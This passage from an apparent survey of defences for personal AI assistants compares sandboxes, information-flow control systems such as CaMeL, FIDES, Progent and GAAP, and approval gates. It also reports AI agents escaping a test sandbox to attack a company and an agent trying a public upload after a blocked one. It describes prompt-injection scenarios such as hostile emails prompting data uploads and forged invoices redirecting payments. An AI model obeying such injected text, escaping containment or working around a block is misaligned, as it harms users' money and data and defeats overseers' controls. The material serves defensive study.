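| WebAssembly runtime | The runtime and the functions it provides | A flaw in either | Often slower code, and programs need a special version |
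| Small virtual machine | The hardware, through a program called the virtual machine monitor, and mounted folders | Usually a flaw in the monitor | Extra memory, and tools to install again |
| Cloud computer | Nothing on the user's device, unless the user connects it | A flaw in the vendor's systems, which would still not open the user's device | Network delays, a subscription, and a vendor that holds the data |

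The order is only approximate. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that how microVMs compare with the rules macOS can enforce on a process depends on the attack. A sandbox's strength also depends on its setup. *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (Long, 2026) explains that any user who can run Docker, the most popular container software, can easily get full control of the computer. In November, Long moved all his coding agents into a virtual machine, mainly because he feared that a kernel flaw would let malware steal his password vault.

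In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Prasakis describes how they found and exploited a chain of flaws to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone isn't enough to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of sandboxes. An assistant sorting newsletters has much less reason to look for kernel flaws, but a malicious skill could include a ready-made attack.

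### Files, secrets and network addresses

Whatever the type of sandbox, somebody has to decide what goes into it and what can leave.

Mounting a folder makes it available inside the sandbox, either read-only or writable. For the running task, the assistant needs one writable folder for saving the plumber's PDF and no access to the rest of the disk. Read-only access stops a program from deleting documents but not from reading them, so Codex's arrangement on Windows would still expose a tax return to a program that only needed to read an invoice.

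The second decision is which secrets to put inside the sandbox, including passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to call online services. A credential proxy handles keys much as a credential broker handles passwords. It runs outside the sandbox and adds the key to each outgoing request. An attacker who controls the sandbox can't copy the key, but can send requests through the proxy for as long as that control lasts.

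Some keys may have to go inside the sandbox. Long's agents need keys for several services, so he gives each key as few permissions as he can. He also limits the credit available on each key because his assistant "doesn’t understand the value of money".

Network access is the third decision, and the one people most easily leave open. Suppose the sandbox contains only the folder of saved invoices, but the assistant can reach any address on the internet. A hostile email tells it to upload the folder to a "document checker", and it runs the command. The assistant has used only the folder it was given, as the file rules require, but two years of invoices are now on a stranger's server. The mail is even more exposed, because it reaches the assistant through a connector and may never be in a folder, so the file rules don't apply to it.

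A network boundary also needs a file boundary. If a program in the sandbox can write anywhere on the disk, it can change a script that the computer runs at the next login, outside the sandbox and with full network access. Anthropic's *Making Claude Code More Secure and Autonomous with Sandboxing* (2025), which describes the sandbox for its coding agent, gives the same two reasons for requiring both boundaries.

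Sandboxes usually restrict network traffic with an allowlist, which blocks every address except those on a short list. The software that enforces it has to run outside the sandbox, where a hostile program can't change it. The idea is much older than AI assistants. In *Partitioning my digital life into security domains*, Rutkowska (2011) describes dividing her computer into virtual machines with Qubes OS, an operating system built for this. Her work virtual machine could connect only to her work mail server. She used another for work that needed the web, and kept confidential documents and encryption keys off it.

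A similar split would suit the plumber task. One sandbox could reach only the mail service and the model's provider, and another could open web pages but contain no mail. An instruction hidden in an email then couldn't make the assistant send anything to an attacker's website. But if the plumber's invoice links to a payment page, somebody has to copy the link and the amount from one sandbox to the other. Rutkowska thought most users would want something simpler than her scheme.

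Data can leak even through a short allowlist. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules permitted. Allowlists often include code-hosting sites, and if the assistant can upload to one, an attacker can open an account there to receive the data. An attacker can also get a program to put stolen text in a site name and look up its address, so the filter has to cover lookups as well as connections.

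### How IronClaw and NemoClaw performed

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well such boundaries work in four OpenClaw-type programs. They argue that software should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and enforce its rules even when the model has been deceived.

IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritizes security, runs tools in a WebAssembly runtime, where they can reach only a workspace folder and an allowlist of web addresses. These limits don't apply to tools that the assistant calls through a separate server. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. It makes the system files and settings read-only, keeps credentials where the assistant can't directly reach them, and filters network traffic at a gateway. The researchers also tested OpenClaw and Nanobot,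 a version with very little code.

Researchers ran 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through messages to the assistant. Each program ran on a virtual machine that they reset before every attack. A monitor in the kernel recorded what happened, so they didn't have to rely on the assistant's own report of what it did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

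| Target of the attacks | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protected files, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

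Sandboxing made protected files, settings and secrets much safer. All five attacks on them worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, and at most one worked on each of the others. Small mistakes let the researchers change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks, but it is off by default and works only on Linux, so many of its users won't have this protection.

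The totals are less useful for choosing a program. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. NemoClaw did worse overall, although the researchers rate its sandbox as the most complete of the four. Its container separates the assistant from the rest of the computer, but doesn't separate one user's session or one skill's data from another's. Attacks on other users' sessions pose little risk to someone who is an assistant's only user, but a malicious skill that can alter the assistant's memory is a risk to everyone.

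Of the four, only NemoClaw prevented the assistant from fetching any web address an attacker chose. IronClaw failed this test even though it has an allowlist. None of the four prevented an attacker from making the assistant send messages to other people. A network filter that allows a chat service doesn't necessarily control who receives the messages. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker can get around a filter on one channel by using another, so the same rules have to cover web browsing, email, messaging and commands.

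The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most attacks still worked, though some needed different wording. This supports their view that the flaws are mainly in the software around the model.

### SideKernel and its missing parts

SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, runs a coding agent in a microVM on a Mac. He assumes that the agent, through an injected instruction or its own error, is hostile and has full control inside the microVM. The design therefore depends on two boundaries, one between the microVM and the Mac, and the other between the microVM and the rest of the network.

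The user starts SideKernel in a folder, which becomes readable and writable inside the sandbox. The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user has to approve the request outside the sandbox. A credential proxy on the Mac adds the agent's login to its requests. A network switch can block all outside traffic except the connection to Claude, and the user has to approve turning the network back on.

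Prasakis accepted some risks to make SideKernel easier to use. The agent can delete anything in the shared folder, and if it starts a server inside the sandbox, that server automatically becomes available to other programs on the Mac. He also lists four parts he hasn't built:

- a store for secrets other than Claude's login
- an allowlist for chosen network addresses
- a log of files and programs used inside the sandbox
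- a log of the outside addresses the agent contacted

The missing allowlist matters most for a personal assistant. Blocking the network cuts the assistant off from the mail service and the bank, but opening it fully lets the assistant send the invoice anywhere, so the plumber task needs access limited to certain sites. Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source rival, already lists the sites the sandbox has contacted and lets the user allow or block each one while the agent is working.

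Prasakis scored both products on 23 tests of features such as sharing files and keeping installed programs after a restart. Each passed 19, while three other products each passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel himself, and the tests only checked whether a feature existed. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and he gives no measurements of how much it slows programs down.

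### Cloud computers and browsers

Users can open their dot's cloud computer at any time to see what the dot is doing, according to Engadget. If a dot downloads a malicious program while trying to open the plumber's PDF, the program runs on the cloud computer, not on the user's laptop. Connecting a dot to a PC removes part of this separation, because the dot can then control the PC.

A cloud computer that holds the user's login sessions is still worth attacking. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Once the user has signed in to a site through it, anyone with the cookie can get into the account without the password or the second login code. The browser also keeps working after the user switches off their own computer.

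Vendors set very different network rules. news.baeke.info (2026) summarises an August test in which Willison found that the sandbox of ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, appeared to allow connections to any site by default. Claude's equivalent allowed connections only to a short list of sites. ChatGPT Work's sessions also shared files, so a change made in one was immediately visible in another. Sharing files would weaken the arrangement in which one session reads the invoice and another pays it, because a hostile instruction could pass between them in a file.

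Browsers are difficult to sandbox from outside because a single browser holds the user's sessions on many sites. In *ceLLMate* (2025), Meng, Feng and colleagues describe a sandbox that runs as a browser extension. The position of a click doesn't show whether it archives a message or sends money, so ceLLMate uses a map of each site to translate what the browser does into named actions. A policy then sets which actions are allowed. For the newsletters, it could allow searching and archiving but not sending.

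The website's owner writes some of the rules, and an automated step selects and adapts them to the user's request. The ceLLMate paper reports that the system blocked several kinds of prompt injection with negligible slowdown. But its protection depends on good maps and sensible policies, and a website's owner may have little reason to write either for other companies' assistants.

### Whether sandboxes make assistants useless

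An assistant that can't open files or reach websites is safe but can't do much. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Only 38 per cent of those 68 currently ran them in a sandbox, and about 10 per cent had stopped doing so. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about networking, and seven about sharing files.

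These inconveniences don't show that sandboxes stop agents from doing useful work. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, and only four of the 33 complained that their sandbox was slow. Of the 35 people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey was informal, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among agent users in general.

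A sandbox can also make an assistant more convenient, because it doesn't have to ask permission for actions that can't do harm outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use of Claude Code. Long has turned off every prompt for the agents in his virtual machine. Alpert (2025) finds virtual machines and cloud environments a bit more annoying to set up, but likes being able to run several sessions at once and give everyone on a team the same environment.

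Anthropic's figure is for its own product, and it measures interruptions, not accidents prevented. It also concerns programming, where much of the work is editing files and running tests in one folder. A personal assistant's riskiest actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, take effect on somebody else's server. The assistant would still need to ask the user about those, even with a sandbox, so interruptions would probably fall by less than they do in programming.

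Long's virtual machine is convenient and protects his password vault and his own files, as he intended. But its firewall lets the agents reach the internet, so an agent could still send out the project files it is working on. That may be a reasonable risk for a programmer with limited keys and mostly replaceable files, but it would be a poor one for an assistant with access to somebody's mailbox.

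### Paying the wrong account from a perfect sandbox

Suppose a developer builds an inescapable sandbox for the plumber task. The sandbox contains one empty folder, a proxy outside it holds the access tokens, and the assistant can reach only the mail service, the bank and the model's provider. Now suppose the assistant receives a forged invoice.

1. The assistant saves the PDF in the folder and reads the fraudster's account number.
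2. It sends the bank a request to pay that account.
3. The bank's address is on the allowlist, so the network filter lets the request through, and the proxy adds the token.
4. The bank pays the fraudster.

The assistant stayed within every boundary of the sandbox, which is designed to let it make approved calls to outside services, and this was one of those calls. Replacing the container with a virtual machine, or the laptop with a cloud computer, would make no difference, and resetting the sandbox to an earlier state wouldn't recover the money.

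The same limit applies when an assistant makes a mistake without being attacked. A sandbox around OpenClaw would have protected the other files on Yue's computer, but not her mail, because she had given the assistant permission to change her mailbox. Muse had its own virtual machine, but it still sent Robb's home address to everyone who made him an offer.

A final check by the user helps only if the user notices the error. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, require approval and a fingerprint or similar check, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, though dots can also use payment methods saved on shops' websites. A fingerprint confirms who approved the payment but not that the account belongs to the plumber, so catching the forgery still depends on comparing the account number with earlier payments.

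## Fixed rules on where private data may go

Ordinary code can compare the account number on an invoice with earlier payments, but only if it has data showing which number came from the invoice and which from the user's own records. In the usual working loop, both numbers become text in one context window, and the model's tool call includes an account number without its source. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four OpenClaw-type programs they tested.

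Information-flow control tracks where data came from. Software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before every tool call. The model may propose any call, but ordinary code with fixed rules decides whether the call goes ahead. If the labels are correct and the rules are sensible, the protection holds even when an email has completely deceived the model.

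### How labels work

Information-flow control dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to assistants by attaching two kinds of label to data. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if a stranger could have influenced it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

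label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers on both lists, so {user, plumber, bank} ⊔ {user, bank} = {user, bank}.

Suppose the first list belongs to the plumber's invoice and the second to the user's bank balance. A note that uses both may go to the bank but not to the plumber. The payee can see a payment's reference field, so this restriction would stop a hostile email from getting the assistant to put the balance there.

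Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first allows a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if both the decision to make it and its details come from trusted data. The second allows the assistant to send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers. The second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, because a stranger's text can still trigger a call, but it limits what that call can disclose.

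Labelling is difficult with language models because nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input shaped its output. The safe choice is to give the output the strictest label attached to anything the model has read. In an ordinary assistant, one email would then make the whole context window untrusted, and the first rule would block every payment. Assistant designs differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

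### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

1. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
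3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools, and the program can require its answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records which values came from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against those records.

For the running task, the planner might write something like this:

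```
for message in search_mail(older_than_days=90):
    if ask_quarantined("Is this a newsletter?", message, answer=YesNo):
        archive(message)

invoice = search_mail("plumber invoice", newest=True)
bill = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account number",
                       invoice, answer=AmountAndAccount)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward other mail. Only the quarantined model reads the invoice, and that model can't forward anything. The planner wrote the program without seeing the invoice, so the instruction can't add a step. For the newsletters, the quarantined model judges each message separately, so a hostile message can get itself archived but can't make the assistant archive the bank's fraud warning.

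The interpreter needs labels because the stranger can still influence the values the program uses. Here the address book also holds the account numbers of people the user has paid, and the developer has allowed the bank to read payment details.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Allowed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, £184 | The invoice, through the quarantined model | Untrusted | User, plumber, bank |
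| Payee's account number | The invoice, through the quarantined model | Untrusted | User, plumber, bank |
| Plumber's entry in the address book | The user typed it in last year | Trusted | User, bank |

A workable policy might allow a payment if the account number matches a trusted entry in the address book and the amount is below £500. Requiring the amount to be trusted as well would block every emailed invoice, because the amount always comes from somebody else. If a forged invoice gives a new account number, the interpreter can refuse the payment or ask the user.

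CaMeL records where values came from, which fixes a weakness in an earlier design. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between a model with tools and a quarantined model. The CaMeL researchers pointed out that an attacker could still mislead the quarantined model into returning the wrong email address, and the model with tools would then use that address without seeing it. Willison accepts the criticism and calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI.

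A label is useful only if the policy checks it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives an example in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label up to the point of sending, but the sample policy checks only the subject and body, so the message is queued to go out.

Splitting the work can also improve privacy. The planner's provider sees the user's request but not the mail, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

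### FIDES and hidden variables

CaMeL's planner must fix its program before any email is opened. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary assistant does. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

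The planner may also open the variable, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do afterwards. A safer option is to ask a quarantined model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the mailbox contains an unpaid bill from the plumber. A stranger may be able to make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into a single yes or no, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer.

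That reasoning doesn't extend to account numbers. An eight-digit account number can't contain an instruction either, but if it's wrong, the whole payment can go to a fraudster.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one strong type of attack. An ordinary assistant with no rules carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and, by the researchers' own count, none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers judged these harmless or blocked.

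However, the labels favoured the defence, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a clear test of whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a developer labelling a real mailbox has no list of future attacks to work from.

The rules also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistants completed, in tests with no attack.

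| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES kept more of the assistant's usefulness than adding rules to an ordinary assistant did, except in travel, where most tasks don't need a trusted context and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES's travel result rose to 68 per cent. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably confuse the variable names less often.

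A better model wouldn't recover all the lost tasks. In many banking tasks, the assistant had to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment, as the researchers intended. Paying a plumber from an emailed invoice is a similar task.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for rules about which tools an assistant may call and with what arguments. A rule might allow payments only to account 12345678 and only up to £200. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, but it doesn't track where the values in a call came from. Developers can add this check between an existing assistant and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires a different kind of assistant.

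Few users would write such rules for every request, so a model writes them from the user's words and may revise them as the task goes on. The danger is that a hostile email will influence a revision. Progent therefore compares the old policy with the new one using an SMT solver, a program that can check a logical statement for all possible values. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the software automatically accepts a new policy *P′* only when

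*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy may remove permissions, but it may add one only if the user approves or a setting chosen in advance allows it.

This works well against an email that asks the assistant to forward mail, because the original request gave no reason to allow sending. The forged invoice is harder to stop. When the task begins, the model that writes the policy may not know the plumber's account number, so it might allow payment to any account. After reading the invoice, it could narrow the rule to the forger's account. The solver would accept this change, since the new policy allows fewer payments. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

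In their AgentDojo tests, also with GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little effect on ordinary tasks. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent for relying on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it revised the policy. The solver addresses this well, but the main test results don't show its benefit. The researchers approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates come from the policies the model wrote. In a separate AgentDojo test where a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent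 of revisions added permissions, so the reviewer had few to check.

### An execution environment for user data

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planner and the user's request can be trusted. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions and suppose that an attacker can see everything the model reads, choose everything it writes, and control some or all of the services it contacts. Their system, GAAP, is meant to ensure that even this attacker learns only the private data that the user has agreed to share with the model's provider or with those services.

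GAAP runs alongside the assistant's software, typically on the user's own machine.

1. The user refers to private data by name, such as "my date of birth", and doesn't type the value into the request. GAAP keeps the values in its own database.
2. The model writes a plan in a very simple language that contains only tool calls and if-statements.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with the items it came from.
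4. Before a tool call, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed each item to go to that recipient. If there is no earlier decision, it asks the user and can save the answer.
5. GAAP records what it disclosed. If a service later returns data, that data carries the labels of anything private the service might be repeating.

GAAP's record of past disclosures helps with leaks that span several tasks. Suppose an assistant gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in. A week later, the user asks the assistant to email the booking confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, and GAAP can warn the user because it recorded the earlier disclosure.

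GAAP also covers a type of leak that FIDES does not. If a plan contacts one website when the user's balance is high and another when it is low, the choice of website reveals something about the balance. GAAP puts the balance's label on every call that depends on the choice. FIDES tracks only data that the assistant passes along directly, because Costa and colleagues thought the stricter rule would block too much.

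For each service, somebody has to write annotations listing who receives the data. An email, for example, reaches both the mail provider and the recipient. Without annotations, GAAP might ask the user for permission to share every file on the computer with everyone they could email. Stanley and colleagues say the annotations take minutes to write, and they hope volunteers will maintain a public collection. That collection would need careful checking, because a mistake in an annotation could let data reach the wrong recipient.

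The researchers tested seven attacks across 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP, while all seven worked at least once on an unprotected assistant. Five worked when a second model reviewed the assistant's tool calls, and five worked against Conseca, which has an isolated model write the rules.

GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected assistant. On AgentDojo the two performed about equally, while on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected turns, GAAP did 10 per cent worse. For those two benchmarks the researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure, so the results show how much planning and tracking reduce performance, but not what happens when a user refuses one.

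Some failures came from instructions that the planner wrote too early. In one task, it told the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model chose a message from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that message without checking it.

Running AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost about $81 with GAAP and $28 without it. GAAP also raised the average task time from 28 seconds to 188. The delay wouldn't matter much for an overnight job, but three minutes is a long wait for an answer to a quick question.

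GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it couldn't reuse saved answers. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers may help less in everyday use, where requests are more varied. Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task, partly because its model often classified a disclosure as safe without asking the user.

GAAP protects privacy but is not designed to ensure that the assistant's actions are correct. A hostile email could still make the assistant archive the school's messages, because archiving them discloses no private data.

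### The AI Workflow Store

Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, think assistants shouldn't improvise a plan for every request. Companies normally spend weeks designing payment software, testing it and attacking it to find weaknesses before they release it, whereas an assistant may write the equivalent in seconds and immediately run it on somebody's bank account.

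The researchers, most of them at Google, propose a shared collection of tested workflows. If one suits the task, the user's assistant fills in the details and runs it. If not, a group of AI coding agents designs one, tests it and attacks it, and human developers review the result where necessary. This work is expensive, but many people could use the same workflow, such as one for paying an emailed invoice.

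One example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An improvised program searches for mail from Bob and books whatever it finds. A more careful design adds a button to recommendations that link to a trusted booking site, much as Gmail offers to add an event to a calendar, and the user clicks the right button. An attacker who fools the model can then make a button appear in the wrong place but can't make a booking.

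A similar workflow for the plumber could recognise invoices, extract the amount and account number, compare them with earlier payments, and show a "Pay" button beside the message. It could also include the idempotency key to prevent duplicate payments. Testers could try hundreds of invoices, including scanned copies and invoices from two different people called Bob. This work requires no new discovery, but an assistant with ten seconds to write a plan is unlikely to do it.

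OpenClaw's skills offer much weaker protection than workflows in the store would. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill usually describes how to do a job, and the model still chooses the tool calls each time. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions. A workflow would fix at least some of the steps in code, so one for booking hotels could never delete files.

Limiting the assistant to fixed workflows makes it less flexible. Suppose the plumber offers a discount for paying two invoices together, and no workflow covers that. The assistant could refuse, or make the user wait while the coding agents build one. It could also improvise and request a workflow for next time, but then the user would have no more protection than today. Combining existing workflows would cover more requests, but the combinations may be untested.

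A shared store would also attract attackers, who might get a malicious workflow accepted or disguise one so that assistants choose it over the genuine version. Malicious skills on ClawHub suggest that this is a realistic risk.

The proposal has no experimental results. Geambasu and colleagues present both main claims as hypotheses: that AI agents can do this engineering well enough, and that people's requests are similar enough to share the work. The second seems likely for invoices but less likely for the unusual requests that make a general assistant appealing.

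### Security and completed tasks compared

The published results don't support a ranking, because the researchers used different models, attacks and definitions of success.

| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo with GPT-5, run by Stanley and colleagues | Not measured in this test | Fewer than GAAP |
| FIDES | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | Average of the four environments fell from 84% to 50% |
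| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same as without it |
| GAAP | Its developers' own 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven types and none | Two fewer than without it |
| AI Workflow Store | None | No data | No data |

Progent seems to offer the best trade-off, but its 1.0 per cent and the zero for FIDES are different kinds of result. Attackers may eventually get past Progent by rewording their attacks, but rewording doesn't work against FIDES if the labels are correct and the policy covers the action. For an assistant that can start payments, this difference is a strong reason to accept completing fewer tasks.

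CaMeL's results depend heavily on the benchmark. Its developers, quoted by Willison, say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, where the request usually gives enough information to plan ahead. On AgentDyn it completed no tasks, according to that benchmark's developers. Stanley and colleagues, who relay this result, attribute it to CaMeL's inability to adapt its plan to what it finds along the way.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison between assistants with and without fixed rules is unfair to the rules. Researchers test the protected assistant with nobody available to approve a blocked call, and the unprotected one as if every action were acceptable. In practice, many products ask the user before any consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure TCR@*k*, the share of tasks an assistant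 completes with at most *k* requests for approval. TCR@0 is the share it completes without asking.

Rules can make an assistant more convenient, because it needs to ask for approval only when a call may break one. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut approval requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and, when no approvals were given, completed up to 9 per cent more tasks.

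This argument is persuasive for assistants that already ask about every payment, but weaker for products whose users have turned off most approvals, because the rules would add interruptions there.

### When the forged invoice gets through

A genuine-looking invoice with a false account number can pass several of these checks. GAAP can let the payment through because the user has allowed payment details to go to the bank. If the bank's annotation treats each payee as a separate recipient, GAAP may ask the user for permission to share data with a new payee, but this doesn't check whether the payee is the plumber. Progent accepts the payment if its policy allows any account.

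The policy suggested for CaMeL stops the forgery because it compares the account number with a trusted entry. But it also blocks the first payment to any new plumber, and payments to a real plumber who has changed banks. The developer could relax the policy to trust an account number if the email really came from the plumber's address, which mail servers can often verify. The policy would then also accept an account number sent by a criminal who had broken into the plumber's mailbox.

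The address book needs protection as well. If the software drops the untrusted label when it saves an account number from an invoice, a forged number becomes a trusted entry. *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that work across several requests, keeps the restrictions on anything its quarantined model produces from untrusted text. Someone eventually has to confirm a new account number, preferably by calling the plumber on a phone number that isn't on the invoice.

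A trusted value can also be wrong for the task. If the planner confuses the two Bobs, the payment still goes through because the landlord's account number is trusted too. Tracking where data came from doesn't prevent this mistake, but a tested workflow could at least show the full name and ask which Bob the user meant.

### Who writes the rules

Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for access permissions. He is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date.

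Vendors could supply default rules, such as never paying a new account without asking the user. These would probably cover the most harmful actions, but a vendor doesn't know that one user pays a different builder every week and another has paid the same four bills for years. A model can write more specific rules, as in Progent, but may misinterpret the request. GAAP builds its permissions from the user's answers, which suits people with different habits but requires more questions at the start.

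Geambasu and colleagues also object that rules written from the user's request assume the request is safe. A user in a hurry might ask the assistant to skip the confirmation step on a payment, and a policy that follows that request would remove the protection.

### Requests that can't be planned in advance

A planner can predict the steps needed for "Pay the plumber's invoice", but not for "Deal with whatever came in this week", where the right actions depend on the mail. In AgentDojo, 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks depend on what the assistant finds, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

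Even a simple request can require a step that wasn't planned. If the plumber's email contains only a link to a shared document with the bill in it, a CaMeL program written to read the email has no step for opening the document. Progent could add permission to open it, but expanding permissions needs approval. GAAP can send a result back to the model for a new plan if the user lets the model's provider see that result. Every later call then carries the labels of the data the model has read.

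Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If the email lists ten tasks, the user then gives one approval instead of ten. This is convenient when the email is from a colleague and the user has read it properly, but the endorsement also covers any instructions hidden in the email.

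## Approval before an action

An approval is a step in which an action waits until the user, or a separate check, allows it. Several of the designs above rely on one, because somebody has to decide what happens when the plumber's account number is new. Agreeing to one payment of £184 to one account is a much narrower form of consent than endorsing a whole email.

### Where the approval has to sit

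The approval belongs in step 3 of the working loop, where ordinary software reads the tool call before executing it. When the model generates a call to pay the plumber, the software holds it, prompts the user for approval, and contacts the bank only if the user approves. The model can't bypass this approval because only the software can access the bank.

A developer could instead write "always ask before paying" in the model's instructions, but the model may lose or ignore that sentence, as happened with Yue's instruction.

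In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested both methods on coding agents, using a one-page file of written rules and a gate, a simple filter with no model in it. Agents attempted forbidden requests in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every request. In seven of the 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the simulated service. Five runs with attempts are too few to tell whether the written rules had any effect, but the gate worked without the agents having to remember a rule.

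The rules file told agents to add idempotency keys and to do exactly what the task asked, but the two instructions conflicted on these tasks. Codex added the keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent.

An approval requirement has to cover every route to the same result. If the bank connector requires approval but the browser doesn't, the assistant can pay through the bank's website. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt.

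### A poor request and a good one

Here is a poor request for the plumber's payment:

```
Your assistant wants to use your bank account.
[Always allow]   [Allow]   [Cancel]
```

An approval prompt for a payment may show neither the payee nor the amount. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes users who get such prompts as essentially guessing. The problem is worse when the prompt has a button that permits every later payment too.

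A good request might look like this:

```
Pay £184.00 to Bob Hart Plumbing?

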